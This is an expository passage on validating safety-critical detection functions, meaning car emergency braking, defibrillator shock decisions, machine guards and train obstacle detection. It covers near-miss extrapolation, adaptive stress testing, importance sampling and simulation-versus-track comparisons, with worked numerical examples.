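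*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) discusses a strategy in which the manufacturer watches for unusual situations and near misses and corrects the weakness quickly enough to prevent harm from a similar case. Suppose a million cars each drive 15,000 km a year, and one condition causes a false activation every 100 million km. The fleet will have one such event about every two and a half days. If the repair takes 60 days, about 25 more will happen first. That may be acceptable when most of them are harmless.

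Koopman and colleagues point out that such an argument has to deal with "correlated activation of edge cases". If the condition is the first heavy snowfall on a new kind of road marking, thousands of cars may meet it on the same morning, and the 60 days do not help. The argument also fails for extremely rare causes, but for a different reason. The same fleet would see each of Koopman's 100,000 surprises only about once in 11 years but would have about 9,300 surprises a year in total, so correcting one of them prevents almost nothing.

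In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman sees remote human assistance as a large part of the answer for automated vehicles. An emergency braking system can't rely on remote assistance because it has only about a second to respond.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Serious events may be too rare to count even in a large fleet, but milder events of the same kind are more common. In the interview by James, Backhouse proposes measuring how long each false intervention lasts, fitting a curve to the longest durations and using it to estimate the risk of even longer interventions. Braking for less than a tenth of a second does little harm, so a fleet can tolerate it more often than longer braking.

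The usual curve for this purpose is the generalised Pareto distribution. Choose a threshold u and keep only the events longer than u. The probability that such an event exceeds u by more than y is then approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very long events are less unusual. A negative ξ means that no event can exceed a certain length.

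In an invented example, a fleet records 200 false interventions longer than 0.1 seconds, one per 100,000 km. They last 0.15 seconds on average, and none has reached 0.34 seconds, the length above which ISO's example counts a false activation as hazardous. The table shows extrapolations to that length from distributions with slightly different shapes but the same average.

| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Share longer than 0.34 s | Expected distance between hazardous events |
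|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.055 s | 0.3% | 31 million km |
| 0 | 0.050 s | 0.8% | 12 million km |
| 0.1 | 0.045 s | 1.4% | 7 million km |

If the acceptance limit is one hazardous event per 10 million km, the function passes with the first two shapes and fails with the third. With 200 observations, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data could not reliably distinguish the three shapes. The team should therefore compare the limit with the unfavourable end of the interval rather than with the best-fitting curve.

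A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it would not help if long interventions have a different cause from short ones. For example, most short interventions might come from radar noise that disappears after a few measurements, while a long one might come from the shadow of a bridge, which can persist for two seconds. If the fleet has not yet encountered such a shadow, the curve describes only the noise and cannot reliably predict long interventions, however well it fits the data. Fitting a separate curve for each cause is better, but it still leaves out any cause that is unknown.

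Backhouse recommends first investigating the events in which the unwanted behaviour lasted longest, which makes sense if the aim is to remove dangerous weaknesses. But the investigated events are then not a random sample of all false activations, so the Good–Turing estimate applies only to long ones. A team can investigate all the longest events for repair and a random selection of the rest for counting.

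Extrapolation is harder for misses. A team could record how late the function reacts to each pedestrian and extrapolate from slightly late reactions to ones too late to prevent a collision. This works for a detector whose score rises slowly in fog, but not for the reflective strips in the IIHS tests, where two of the cars never slowed. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, there is no reaction time to include when the team fits the curve.

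## Simulation and search for rare failures

A test fleet might drive for years before a pedestrian in reflective strips steps out on an unlit road, but a simulator can run that encounter thousands of times in a night. Teams use simulators to find failures and to estimate how often those failures would happen on the road. The search works best when teams focus the simulations on situations that make the car fail. To estimate how often failures would happen, they also need to know how common each situation is.

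### Adaptive stress testing

Testing randomly chosen encounters finds rare failures slowly, because nearly all encounters are harmless. In adaptive stress testing, a search program learns from each run how to make the tested system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method and applies it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 40 km/h.

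Their car follows a written rule. It stops for the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignores anyone who has not yet left the kerb. The search works as follows:

1. At each time step, the search program chooses six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are accelerations, and four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrian, passes the distorted measurements to the car and moves the car.
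3. The program receives a penalty of log(1 + M), where M measures how far its choices depart from steady walking and error-free sensors.
4. If the car hits the pedestrian, the run ends with no further penalty. If time runs out first, the program receives a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between them.

The large final penalty teaches the program to bring the pedestrian close to the car and then to cause a collision. After that, it can improve only by making the collision less unusual. The search returns a complete sequence of movements and sensor errors, which engineers can replay exactly. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the goal as

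maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

where P is the probability of the whole sequence of states s and choices a, and E is the set of states that count as failures.

In one of the three scenarios, the pedestrian starts four metres from the middle of the car's lane and walks almost normally into the collision, for a total penalty of only 1.7. Koren and colleagues blame the car and suggest that it should look beyond the kerb. In another scenario, the pedestrian starts two metres away and has to turn towards the car, for a penalty of 62. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for that collision, so the designers have nothing to fix.

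These results come from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to make the choices. According to the paper, this method needed less than 1 per cent of the simulator steps that an older tree search needed, but the paper's figures support this for only two of the three scenarios. In the scenario with the penalty of 1.7, it needed 800,000 steps, which is 43 per cent of the tree search's 1.85 million. The gap is probably smaller there because almost any search would find such an easy failure.

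Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable collisions and keep returning the same types of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures. Li and colleagues similarly object that most tests focused on critical situations can reject a car for failing in situations that no car could handle.

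Testers can remove many of the impossible cases by calculating the required braking. To stop within distance d, a car at speed v must brake at v²/(2d). If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car would have to brake at 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage. The function should still reduce the speed of impact, and testers can score that separately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, sort test cases by required braking and leave out both the impossible ones and those that need almost no braking.

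*Adaptive Stress Testing* also describes a variant that searches for situations where one system fails and another does not. A team can use this after retraining to find out what the new version does worse than the old one.

### Scenarios written by language models

Adaptive stress testing can vary only what its designers set it up to vary. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) instead let language models propose whole scenes. They tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around the wall of a circular room in the right order while avoiding obstacles. The robot uses a seven-beam lidar and a navigation network trained by trial and error.

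The generator runs on a laptop. One language model reads descriptions of the room, the robot and its requirements, and drafts four scenarios at a time. A second model criticises each draft, and the first revises it. Ordinary software checks the format, and the simulator runs each scenario 50 times. The generator prompts the first model for similar scenarios if the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, hits obstacles more than 24 times or reaches fewer than three-quarters of the tiles on average. Otherwise, it gives the first model short descriptions of recent scenarios and instructs it to write different ones.

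Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these generated scenarios with two random sets of the same size, with 25,600 runs per set. The robot completed about 82 and 80 per cent of the runs in the random sets. It completed fewer runs and hit more obstacles in the generated scenarios. Two of the three worst scenarios had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In one of them, the robot hit obstacles 144 times in 50 runs. In a revised version with fewer obstacles near the start, it hit obstacles 89 times but ran out of time in 15 runs, up from two.

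It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from clever placement, because the language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles. The random scenarios had a minimum of one or five obstacles and a maximum of ten, and some had only one tile. A random set with ten obstacles and 20 tiles in every scene would be a fairer comparison. The random sets also covered the floor more evenly, and Hodge and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary.

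The triggering conditions are identified by grouping the written descriptions of the worst scenarios. "Dense cluster near the start" is a plausible candidate, but the description records the language model's plan for the scene, and the planned feature may not be what caused the failure. A tester could check by moving the cluster and rerunning the scene with everything else unchanged.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

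An emergency brake that fails in fewer of the scenes found by a search can still fail more often on the road, because some scenes are more common than others. Suppose a search finds 30 scenes in which version A of the brake misses a pedestrian and five in which version B does. If each of A's scenes occurs once per billion kilometres and each of B's once per 10 million, A misses three pedestrians per 100 million kilometres and B misses 50.

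*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the crash rate as a sum over dangerous scenarios, each weighted by its probability. It proposes measuring the total volume of dangerous scenarios without the weights, which avoids needing large amounts of traffic data. In the example above, that measure could easily favour the wrong version.

When a simulation is designed to provoke failures, the share of runs that end in failure does not show how often the system would fail in normal use. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves around an automated car. The car crashed in about three of every 1,000 drives, each 400 metres long. Among simulated drivers who behaved normally, it crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives, or about 20,000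 times less often. More aggressive simulated drivers would have widened the difference without any change to the car.

### Importance sampling

Feng and colleagues could still estimate the lower rate from the dangerous drives, because they gave each crash a weight. This method is called importance sampling. The simulator draws a test case x with probability q(x) instead of its natural probability f(x), and each failure counts as

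w(x) = f(x) / q(x)

failures. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

For example, suppose a condition is present in 0.1 per cent of demands on the road, and the simulator includes it in half of its runs. Each run with the condition has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 2,000 runs, 1,000 have the condition and 100 of those fail. If no other run fails, the estimate is

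100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001

or one miss in 10,000 demands. With natural sampling, only about two of the 2,000 runs would have the condition, and there would be an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure at all. Collecting 100 failures would take about a million runs.

The 95 per cent margin of error is about a fifth of the estimate, but this precision applies only to failures under the condition, because the calculation assumes that the function never fails without it. Each of the 1,000 ordinary runs has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or almost 2, so a single failure among them would have added 0.001, ten times the estimate. By the rule for tests without a failure, these 1,000 runs support an upper limit of only about 0.3 per cent on the failure rate for ordinary demands.

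Feng and colleagues needed 190 million drives with normal behaviour to reach a given precision, but only 91,000 on average with importance sampling, about 2,100 times fewer. They call the result unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with their simulation of normal traffic. Whether it also agrees with real traffic depends on how realistic the simulation is.

### When the estimate goes wrong

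The estimate is proportional to the natural frequency the team assumes for the condition. If the condition is present in 0.3 per cent of demands rather than the assumed 0.1 per cent, the true miss rate is 0.0003, far outside the margin of error. More runs would narrow that margin but would not correct the estimate.

A failure is harder to notice when the simulator never samples the condition that triggers it. Suppose the function also misses half of all pedestrians pushing wheelbarrows, who account for 0.05 per cent of demands. These misses raise the true miss rate from 0.0001 to 0.00035, but the estimate stays at 0.0001 if the simulator has no wheelbarrows.

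Adding wheelbarrows at a very low rate hardly helps. If they appear in one run in 100,000, there is only a 2 per cent chance that 2,000 runs will include one. A miss in that run would have a weight of 50 and raise the estimate to about 0.025, far too high. Without that miss, the estimate remains too low. The estimate would be correct on average over many repetitions, but the team has only one result.

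The weights can also become extreme in a run with many random steps, because the weights of the steps multiply. If the simulator makes each of three moves 500 times as likely as in normal traffic, a crash that follows them counts as one 125-millionth of a crash. Liu and colleagues limit this by changing the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, the one most likely to cause a crash, and only at critical moments.

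Researchers can check such a method on events whose probability they already know. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* for AI models that choose their actions partly at random. They compared the method's results with separate probability estimates for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion.

### A large driving study

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. They simulated about 3,500 laps of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or one crash every 530 km. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 540,000 km, so Autoware's rate was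 about 1,000 times higher. The same estimate had already appeared in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

The laps also revealed failures the researchers had not anticipated. When another vehicle slightly entered Autoware's path at a small roundabout, the software sometimes planned a new route and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a short list of fixed scenarios would probably not include. The developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it, so the crash rate applies to an earlier version of the software.

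A separate set of tests covered 14 basic skills, and Autoware passed six. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it hit 79 per cent of those who crossed elsewhere. The simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every road user, so poor detection can't explain the collisions.

The crash rate applies to real roads only if the simulated traffic is realistic. Simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. However, the team had adjusted the probabilities of human error to bring simulated crashes closer to real ones, so this match is weaker evidence of realism than it would otherwise be. Crash data not used in the adjustment would provide a better check. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous traffic are biased in how people behave, how vehicles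 move and how often each kind of scene occurs. It uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers.

The printed formula in Part I for the altered behaviour also contradicts the text, which says that the simulator mixes natural and dangerous moves so that every natural move remains possible. The formula leaves out the natural part and multiplies the dangerous part by 3,000, which can't produce a probability distribution. The weights depend on this distribution, so readers can't check them from the paper. If the simulator itself left out the natural moves, it would never sample some of the failures.

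### Simulated rain, glare and clothing

The Michigan crash rate does not measure how cameras perform in bad weather, because the simulated car needed no camera and the study covers only daytime driving under sunny or cloudy skies. Liu and colleagues name the realism of simulated sensor data and the behaviour of other people as the two main gaps between their simulation and reality.

They also drove a real Lincoln with Autoware around the track among virtual vehicles, again giving it exact positions. It crashed in several ways, as it had in the simulation. This is some evidence that the simulation represents the car's steering and braking well enough, but not about the sensors. A Tesla using its own sensors avoided a collision in all ten of its track tests, five of them with a child dummy. The team did not simulate the Tesla, so these results cannot be compared with simulated ones.

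Testing a detector in simulation is harder, because the simulated image has to be accurate in every property that affects the detector, and nobody has a complete list of those properties. Even a small error in a known property can matter. In the earlier fog example, the detector found the pedestrian a tenth of a second before the car had to brake. If the simulated fog has a visibility of 120 metres instead of 100, that margin grows to about a third of a second. A system that needs a margin of a quarter of a second would then stop in time in the simulation, even though it would hit the pedestrian on the road.

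The fog formula also describes only the loss of contrast. Real fog also scatters light from the headlamps back into the camera, and rain leaves drops on the windscreen and reflections on the road. Glare is also difficult to simulate because much of it arises inside the lens and the image sensor, so the simulator needs a model of the particular camera as well as of the street.

AI-generated images can look convincing and still be wrong in ways that affect the detector. A generator that has seen few pedestrians in reflective strips may draw the strips as white cloth, which doesn't send headlamp light straight back towards the car. Two of the three cars in the IIHS tests braked for white clothing in some conditions but not for reflective strips. A simulation that didn't reproduce this difference would be a poor tool for testing how those cars respond to clothing at night.

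These errors matter less in a search than in an estimate. If a simulated failure turns out to be an artefact, the team has only wasted a track run. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which even a crude simulation exposed faults in a robot's navigation. False passes matter most for an estimate, and no team will repeat thousands of simulated passes on a track to find them.

### Paired runs on the track and in simulation

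The most direct way to measure the gap is to stage the same encounter in both places. Suppose a car misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in 10,000 simulated encounters in rain. The team draws 100 of these at random and repeats them on a wet track, with these invented results:

| | Simulation: car stops | Simulation: miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Track: car stops** | 93 | 1 |
| **Track: miss** | 5 | 1 |

The simulation and the track runs agree in 94 per cent of pairs, but the simulation reproduced only one of the six misses on the track. The miss rate in these pairs was 6 per cent on the track and 2 per cent in the simulation. Adding the difference to the miss rate from all 10,000 simulated encounters gives a corrected estimate of 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 11 per cent. The track runs alone give an interval of about 2 to 13 per cent, so the simulated encounters narrow it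 very little.

Perfect agreement would be more useful, but showing it takes many pairs. The team needs 299 pairs without an error to support a claim that the simulation wrongly passes the car in at most 1 per cent of encounters. If the car stopped in all 299 track runs, those runs alone would support a miss rate of at most 1 per cent. Simulation therefore saves track time only when the comparison also holds for other cases, such as different speeds or a later version of the software.

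The detector's scores provide more information than whether the car stops. If the score for a pedestrian in rain is consistently higher in simulated images than in real ones taken from the same position, the simulation is too easy, even if the car stops every time. This comparison needs only a camera and a person standing in the rain, so it costs much less than a braking test.

### Conditions for accepting virtual tests

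EU Regulation 2018/858 on type approval allows virtual tests for certain requirements, but the manufacturer must validate the model against physical tests. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, also requires an assessment of whether the whole set of simulation tools is credible. In the US, a manufacturer can use simulation to help decide whether a car complies with the braking standard, but a car that hits the dummy in NHTSA's track test fails even if it passed in simulation.

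Euro NCAP checks a random sample of the manufacturer's predictions on the track, and this practice would also suit simulated results. However, if ten of 100 predictions are wrong and the laboratory checks ten at random, it has a 33 per cent chance of finding none of the errors. Checking 25 reduces that chance to about 5 per cent. For a learned function, the laboratory should include some cases with rain, low light or unusual clothing, where errors in the simulated images are most likely to change the result.

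## Defibrillators, machine guards and trains

Emergency braking has been the example so far, but the same questions apply to other safety functions: what counts as a demand, what consequences each error has, where test cases come from, which limits apply and which rare conditions the tests don't cover. The answers are quite different for a defibrillator, a guard on a factory machine and an obstacle detector on a train.

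### The decision to give a shock

A defibrillator gives the heart an electric shock to end a rhythm in which it no longer pumps blood properly. The demands are ventricular fibrillation (VF), in which the main chambers quiver instead of beating, and rapid ventricular tachycardia (VT), in which they beat too fast to fill. An automated external defibrillator (AED), the kind found in stations and gyms, records the heart's electrical signal, the electrocardiogram (ECG), through two pads on the chest and decides whether to advise a shock. It should not advise one for a normal rhythm or for asystole, in which the heart has almost no electrical activity and a shock doesn't help.

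A missed shock delays treatment, and the chance of surviving VF falls by 7 to 10 per cent for each minute between collapse and shock, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018), which explains its approval of the Powerheart AEDs. An AED normally repeats its analysis every two minutes, so it can recover from a single miss, but not if it fails on the same patient's rhythm every time. A shock given by mistake can cause VF in a heart that was still pumping.

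The American Heart Association (AHA) published limits for the decision in 1997, and FDA still applied them in April 2025 when it approved Jewel, a defibrillator with a learned detector. Jewel is a patch that patients at risk of cardiac arrest wear day and night. Its detector is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The table gives the limits and the test results from FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025).

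| Rhythm | Minimum recordings | Limit on the result | Limit on the lower confidence bound | Jewel's recordings | Jewel's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse VF | 200 | Over 90% shocked | Over 87% | 203 | 99.5% |
| Rapid VT | 50 | Over 75% shocked | Over 67% | 53 | 100% |
| Normal rhythm | 100 | Over 99% not shocked | Over 97% | 135 | 100% |
| Other organised rhythms | 30 | Over 95% not shocked | Over 88% | 51 | 100% |
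| Asystole | 100 | Over 95% not shocked | Over 92% | 100 | 97% |
| Fine VF | 25 | None; report only | None | 133 | 100% shocked |
| Other VT | 25 | None; report only | None | 26 | 100% shocked |

Sensitivity is the doctors' term for the share of demands that receive a shock, which is one minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of other recordings for which the device advises no shock. The confidence bound is one-sided, at a 90 per cent confidence level. A device that shocks exactly 90 per cent of 200 recordings has a lower bound of about 87 per cent, so the second limit mostly follows from the first limit and the minimum number of recordings.

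IEC 60601-2-4, the international safety standard for defibrillators, has similar limits: sensitivity above 90 per cent for coarse VF and 75 per cent for rapid VT, and specificity above 95 per cent. A 2019 amendment requires devices that include cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in their programmed sequence to interpret the rhythm correctly 20 seconds after the minimum CPR interval, according to iTeh's *EN 60601-2-4:2011/A1:2019* (2019), a retailer's summary. The limits could still change, since the German standards body DIN (2026) published a draft second amendment on 10 July.

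Both documents are stricter about false activations than about misses, whereas the US braking standard tests activation far more thoroughly than false activation. Yet FDA's 2018 list of possible harms ranks failure to identify a shockable rhythm as the most serious. Misses are probably treated more leniently partly because the rhythm can be analysed again two minutes later.

The limits also depend on which rhythms doctors count as a demand. VF is coarse if its amplitude is above 200 microvolts and fine if it is between 100 and 200. In recordings from real rescues between 1999 and 2016, the Powerheart's algorithm, which FDA doesn't describe as learned, recognised over 93 per cent of 1,035 cases of coarse VF but only 56 per cent of 229 cases of fine VF. The algorithm meets the AHA limit because the limit excludes fine VF. If both groups counted, its sensitivity would be about 86 per cent, which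 is too low to meet the limit.

### Why recorded rhythms make testing easier

A rescuer uses an AED only on someone who has collapsed, but the Jewel monitors a patient for weeks, so its false activations need a limit per unit of time. In the trial that supported its approval, 290 patients had 0.36 inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-months (upper confidence limit 1.53), against a target of less than 2. These figures are consistent with two inappropriate shocks in about 560 patient-months.

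During the same period, nine patients received one appropriate shock each. Even if the device missed no demands, nine successes would show only that its miss rate was below 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The evidence about misses therefore comes mainly from the recordings in the table. A carmaker has far more trouble obtaining such demands.

Part of the advantage is the amount of data available. The United States has more than 356,000 cardiac arrests outside hospital every year, and AEDs store the ECG from each rescue they are used in. By contrast, the fleet in the earlier invented example had to drive 150 billion kilometres to collect 299 examples of pedestrians in one rare condition.

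A recorded ECG is also much closer to the real input than a recorded street scene. The heart doesn't react to the algorithm until the shock, so replaying a recording gives new software the same signal it would have received from the patient. By contrast, when a car brakes, it changes everything its camera records afterwards. Developers can use recordings from one device to test another. FDA accepted samples from other AEDs for the Jewel because their pads had the same orientation on the body as the Jewel's. A team that retrains its detector can spend an afternoon rerunning all the recordings in the library that it didn't use for the retraining.

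Misses are also easier to find with AEDs. An emergency brake that doesn't activate may leave no record, but an AED stores the signal for each analysis, even when it advises no shock, so experts can label the rhythm afterwards. Didon, Jekova and colleagues did this for rescues in Paris in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (2024). Three emergency physicians reviewed the recordings and settled disagreements by consensus.

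The Jewel's final test used one recording per person, so its 701 recordings count as 701 independent units. The Powerheart's field results probably contain fewer independent units than analyses, because one rescue can produce several analyses. The eight rescues that the manufacturer excluded for missing or corrupted data contained 52 analyses, an average of 6.5 per rescue.

Unlike a car, the wearable device can also wait before it acts. It starts an alarm only after several ECG segments in a row look shockable, continues the analysis, and then waits eight seconds so that the patient can press a button to defer the shock. A patient in cardiac arrest is unconscious and can't press it, and one who is awake enough to press it probably doesn't need an immediate shock. This reduces false activations with few extra misses, but the delay would be too long for an emergency brake.

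Cummins, Stults and colleagues tested three early devices in *A new rhythm library for testing automatic external defibrillators* and pointed out that a library can't replace field trials. The FDA had little demographic information about the people in the Jewel's ECG database, and the trial included no analyses by sex, age or race. No separate limits exist for children, so *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of paediatric cardiac arrests, used the general population's limits.

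Some defibrillator failures are unrelated to rhythm detection, so a better detector would not prevent them. Powerheart devices were associated with 19 deaths between January 2014 and August 2016. The manufacturer attributed 11 to users who had not removed the pads properly from their liner, five to users who pressed the shock button too early, and three to damaged speakers.

### Chest compressions

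During CPR, a rescuer compresses the patient's chest 100 to 120 times a minute. The compressions add a strong signal to the ECG at frequencies that overlap with those of the heart, so they are a triggering condition for both kinds of error. Most AEDs prompt the rescuer to stop for 8 to 20 seconds while the device analyses the rhythm, but each pause interrupts the flow of blood.

Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, trained neural networks to remove the compression signal. An existing algorithm from the AED manufacturer Defibtech, which FDA has approved, then decides whether to advise a shock. The process has four steps:

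1. A first network cleans 14 seconds of ECG.
2. The Defibtech algorithm classifies the result as shockable or not.
3. A second network cleans the signal again. It comes in two versions, and the system chooses the one whose training data consisted to 80 per cent of the class that the algorithm has just selected.
4. The algorithm classifies the new result. If the two classifications agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, the system gives no decision and analyses the next segment, or asks for a short pause.

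The second network is biased towards confirming the first decision, so a disagreement is a strong sign that something is wrong. Lim and colleagues found that withholding a decision helped much more than letting the second classification decide every case, which raised sensitivity for VF by only half a percentage point over the first network alone.

| Method | VF shocked | VT shocked |
|---|---|---|
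| No cleaning | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| First network only | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Two networks, undecided cases left out | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Two networks, undecided cases counted as no shock | 91.0% | 83.9% |

The last row is calculated from the published rates of undecided cases, which were 6.7 per cent for VF and 11.3 per cent for VT. Its figures are still above the AHA limits but lower than those for the first network alone. The second network makes the decisions more reliable, but fewer patients who need a shock get the right decision from the first 14 seconds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon the next segment produces a decision.

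The networks' training data contained no VT, so the result for VT is decent evidence that they can clean a rhythm absent from training. However, the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Of the 464 people whose recordings were used for testing, 41 had VF and nine had asystole, while the AHA minimums are 200 and 100. Lim and colleagues mixed each recording with compression signals from 40 rescuers, which gives 1,640 combinations for VF but still only 41 patients. Even a perfect result on nine people with asystole would support only a specificity above 77 per cent at the AHA's confidence level, and the required bound is 92 per cent. This gap matters because asystole is the most frequent rhythm in cardiac arrests outside hospital.

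The test also left out several difficult conditions. It contained no polymorphic VT, in which the shape of the beats keeps changing. The compression signal always had about twice the power of the heart signal. Lim and colleagues also excluded 12 compression recordings because they contained pauses of more than a second. They expect more undecided cases in real rescues.

Field results support that expectation. Didon and colleagues evaluated a conventional algorithm in 285 patients treated by the Paris Fire Brigade. The algorithm analyses the rhythm during compressions and prompts a pause only if it finds a shockable one. A second analysis during the pause then confirms or rejects the shock. During compressions, the algorithm recognised 92.9 per cent of VF but correctly rejected a shock in only 86.5 per cent of analyses of asystole. The second analysis correctly rejected a shock in all the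 remaining asystole cases, but it required a median pause of ten seconds and reduced sensitivity for VF to 91.4 per cent. As in the SMIRK braking system, an extra check removed false activations but added a few misses.

The study provides no evidence about normal rhythms during compressions because it contains none. Didon and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that they knew of no evidence that manufacturers had put learned algorithms into AEDs for analysis during CPR.

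Rescuers who give breaths already pause compressions for a few seconds. *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* tested a learned classifier with pauses of different lengths. The classifier performed worst under continuous compressions and improved steadily with longer pauses, and as little as two seconds could be enough to meet the AHA limits. These results are more useful to a developer than an average over all recordings, because they show how much of the triggering condition the function tolerates.

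### People at machines

A guard on a press or robot has to stop the machine before a person reaches the dangerous part. *Sustainability Through Cognition Aware Safety Systems* (2021) lists laser scanners, light curtains, cameras and radar as sensors for this. An unintended activation stops production, which is expensive but usually harmless. A humanoid robot is an exception, since it can fall over when a stop cuts its power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the term "fail-passive gap" for the point at which the usual methods of machine safety no longer apply.

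The conventional sensor is the light curtain, a row of parallel light beams between the worker and the machine. IEC 61496 is the standard for such devices. When an object blocks a beam, the machine stops. Suppose the centres of the beams are 20 millimetres apart and each beam is 10 millimetres wide. An opaque rod 30 millimetres thick then covers at least one whole beam wherever it enters:

smallest object always detected = beam spacing + beam width

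A tester can move a rod of this thickness through the curtain at several places and check that the machine stops each time. The rod is a worst case because any thicker opaque object blocks at least as much light, so the tester doesn't need to repeat the test with hands of different sizes or gloves of different colours. A shiny surface nearby could still reflect light around the rod, but an installer can look for such surfaces.

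The curtain also has to be far enough from the danger for the machine to stop before a hand gets there. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the machine needs 0.2 seconds to stop, that distance is at least 40 centimetres. A camera system that takes 0.1 seconds longer to recognise the hand needs another 20 centimetres.

A learned person detector has no equivalent of the rod, because nobody can rank people from easiest to hardest to detect. A small person standing upright may be easier than a large one crouching behind a pallet. A worker may carry a sheet of cardboard that hides the upper body, or wear dark overalls in front of a dark machine. Reflective strips, which many factory workers wear, help human eyes but don't necessarily help a detector, as the IIHS tests showed. A tester can only sample from this variety, so a pass with one person is little evidence that the system will detect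 another.

The required miss rate is also much lower than for emergency braking. Suppose a worker reaches into a machine's danger zone ten times a day, 250 days a year. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the guard would fail 25 times a year. To keep misses to one in 100 years, the guard can miss at most one demand in 250,000, and supporting that rate takes about 750,000 demands without a miss. Three hundred such machines would record that many in a year, but the demands would vary little because most would come from the same few hundred workers in the same positions.

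A sensible arrangement lets the camera slow the machine when someone approaches and leaves the final stop to a light curtain or scanner. Researchers already use cameras and depth sensors to adjust a robot's speed according to how close people are. If the camera misses someone, the curtain or scanner still stops the machine, so the team doesn't have to demonstrate a miss rate of one in 250,000 for the learned part. The arrangement doesn't work where a robot moves freely among people and no curtain can enclose it.

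The established rules fit conventional guards better than those that use machine learning. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes the EU's Machinery Directive, which set essential health and safety requirements and let manufacturers show compliance through harmonised standards. For protective functions that depend on electronics or software, designers apply a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508. They rate the risk, derive a safety integrity level from it, and choose from the measures listed for that level. These measures address malfunctions, so they don't cover a functional insufficiency such as a detector's poor recognition of crouching workers.

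### Obstacles on the track

A driverless train has to watch the track in place of a driver. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) points out that a driverless freight train has to detect obstacles at different distances than a car does, and also has to work out whether an obstacle is on its own track. The system should not activate for a person on the platform or on the next track.

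Braking distance makes this difficult. A train travelling at 100 km/h and slowing at 0.7 m/s², a plausible rate for steel wheels on steel rails, needs about 550 metres to stop. A car braking at 9 m/s² from the same speed needs 43 metres. The next table shows what a camera records at these two distances if its image is 2,000 pixels high and covers 30 degrees.

| | Car, 43 metres | Train, 550 metres |
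|---|---|---|
| Height of a person 1.75 metres tall | About 155 pixels | About 12 pixels |
| Contrast left in haze with 1,000 metres' visibility | 88% | 19% |
| Distance in the image to a parallel track 4 metres away | – | About 28 pixels |

The contrast comes from the fog formula in the section on known conditions. Haze that barely affects a car's camera removes four-fifths of the contrast at the train's braking distance, so a list of triggering conditions for cars would be a poor guide for trains. The track may also disappear round a bend long before 550 metres, and then no detector can spot an obstacle early enough for the train to stop. A fair test has to treat such cases separately, as it does when a pedestrian steps out too close to a car.

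An unnecessary emergency stop by a train delays traffic, and standing passengers may fall. It seldom causes a rear-end collision, because signals keep the next train at a distance. A train can therefore tolerate more false activations than a car can for each miss avoided.

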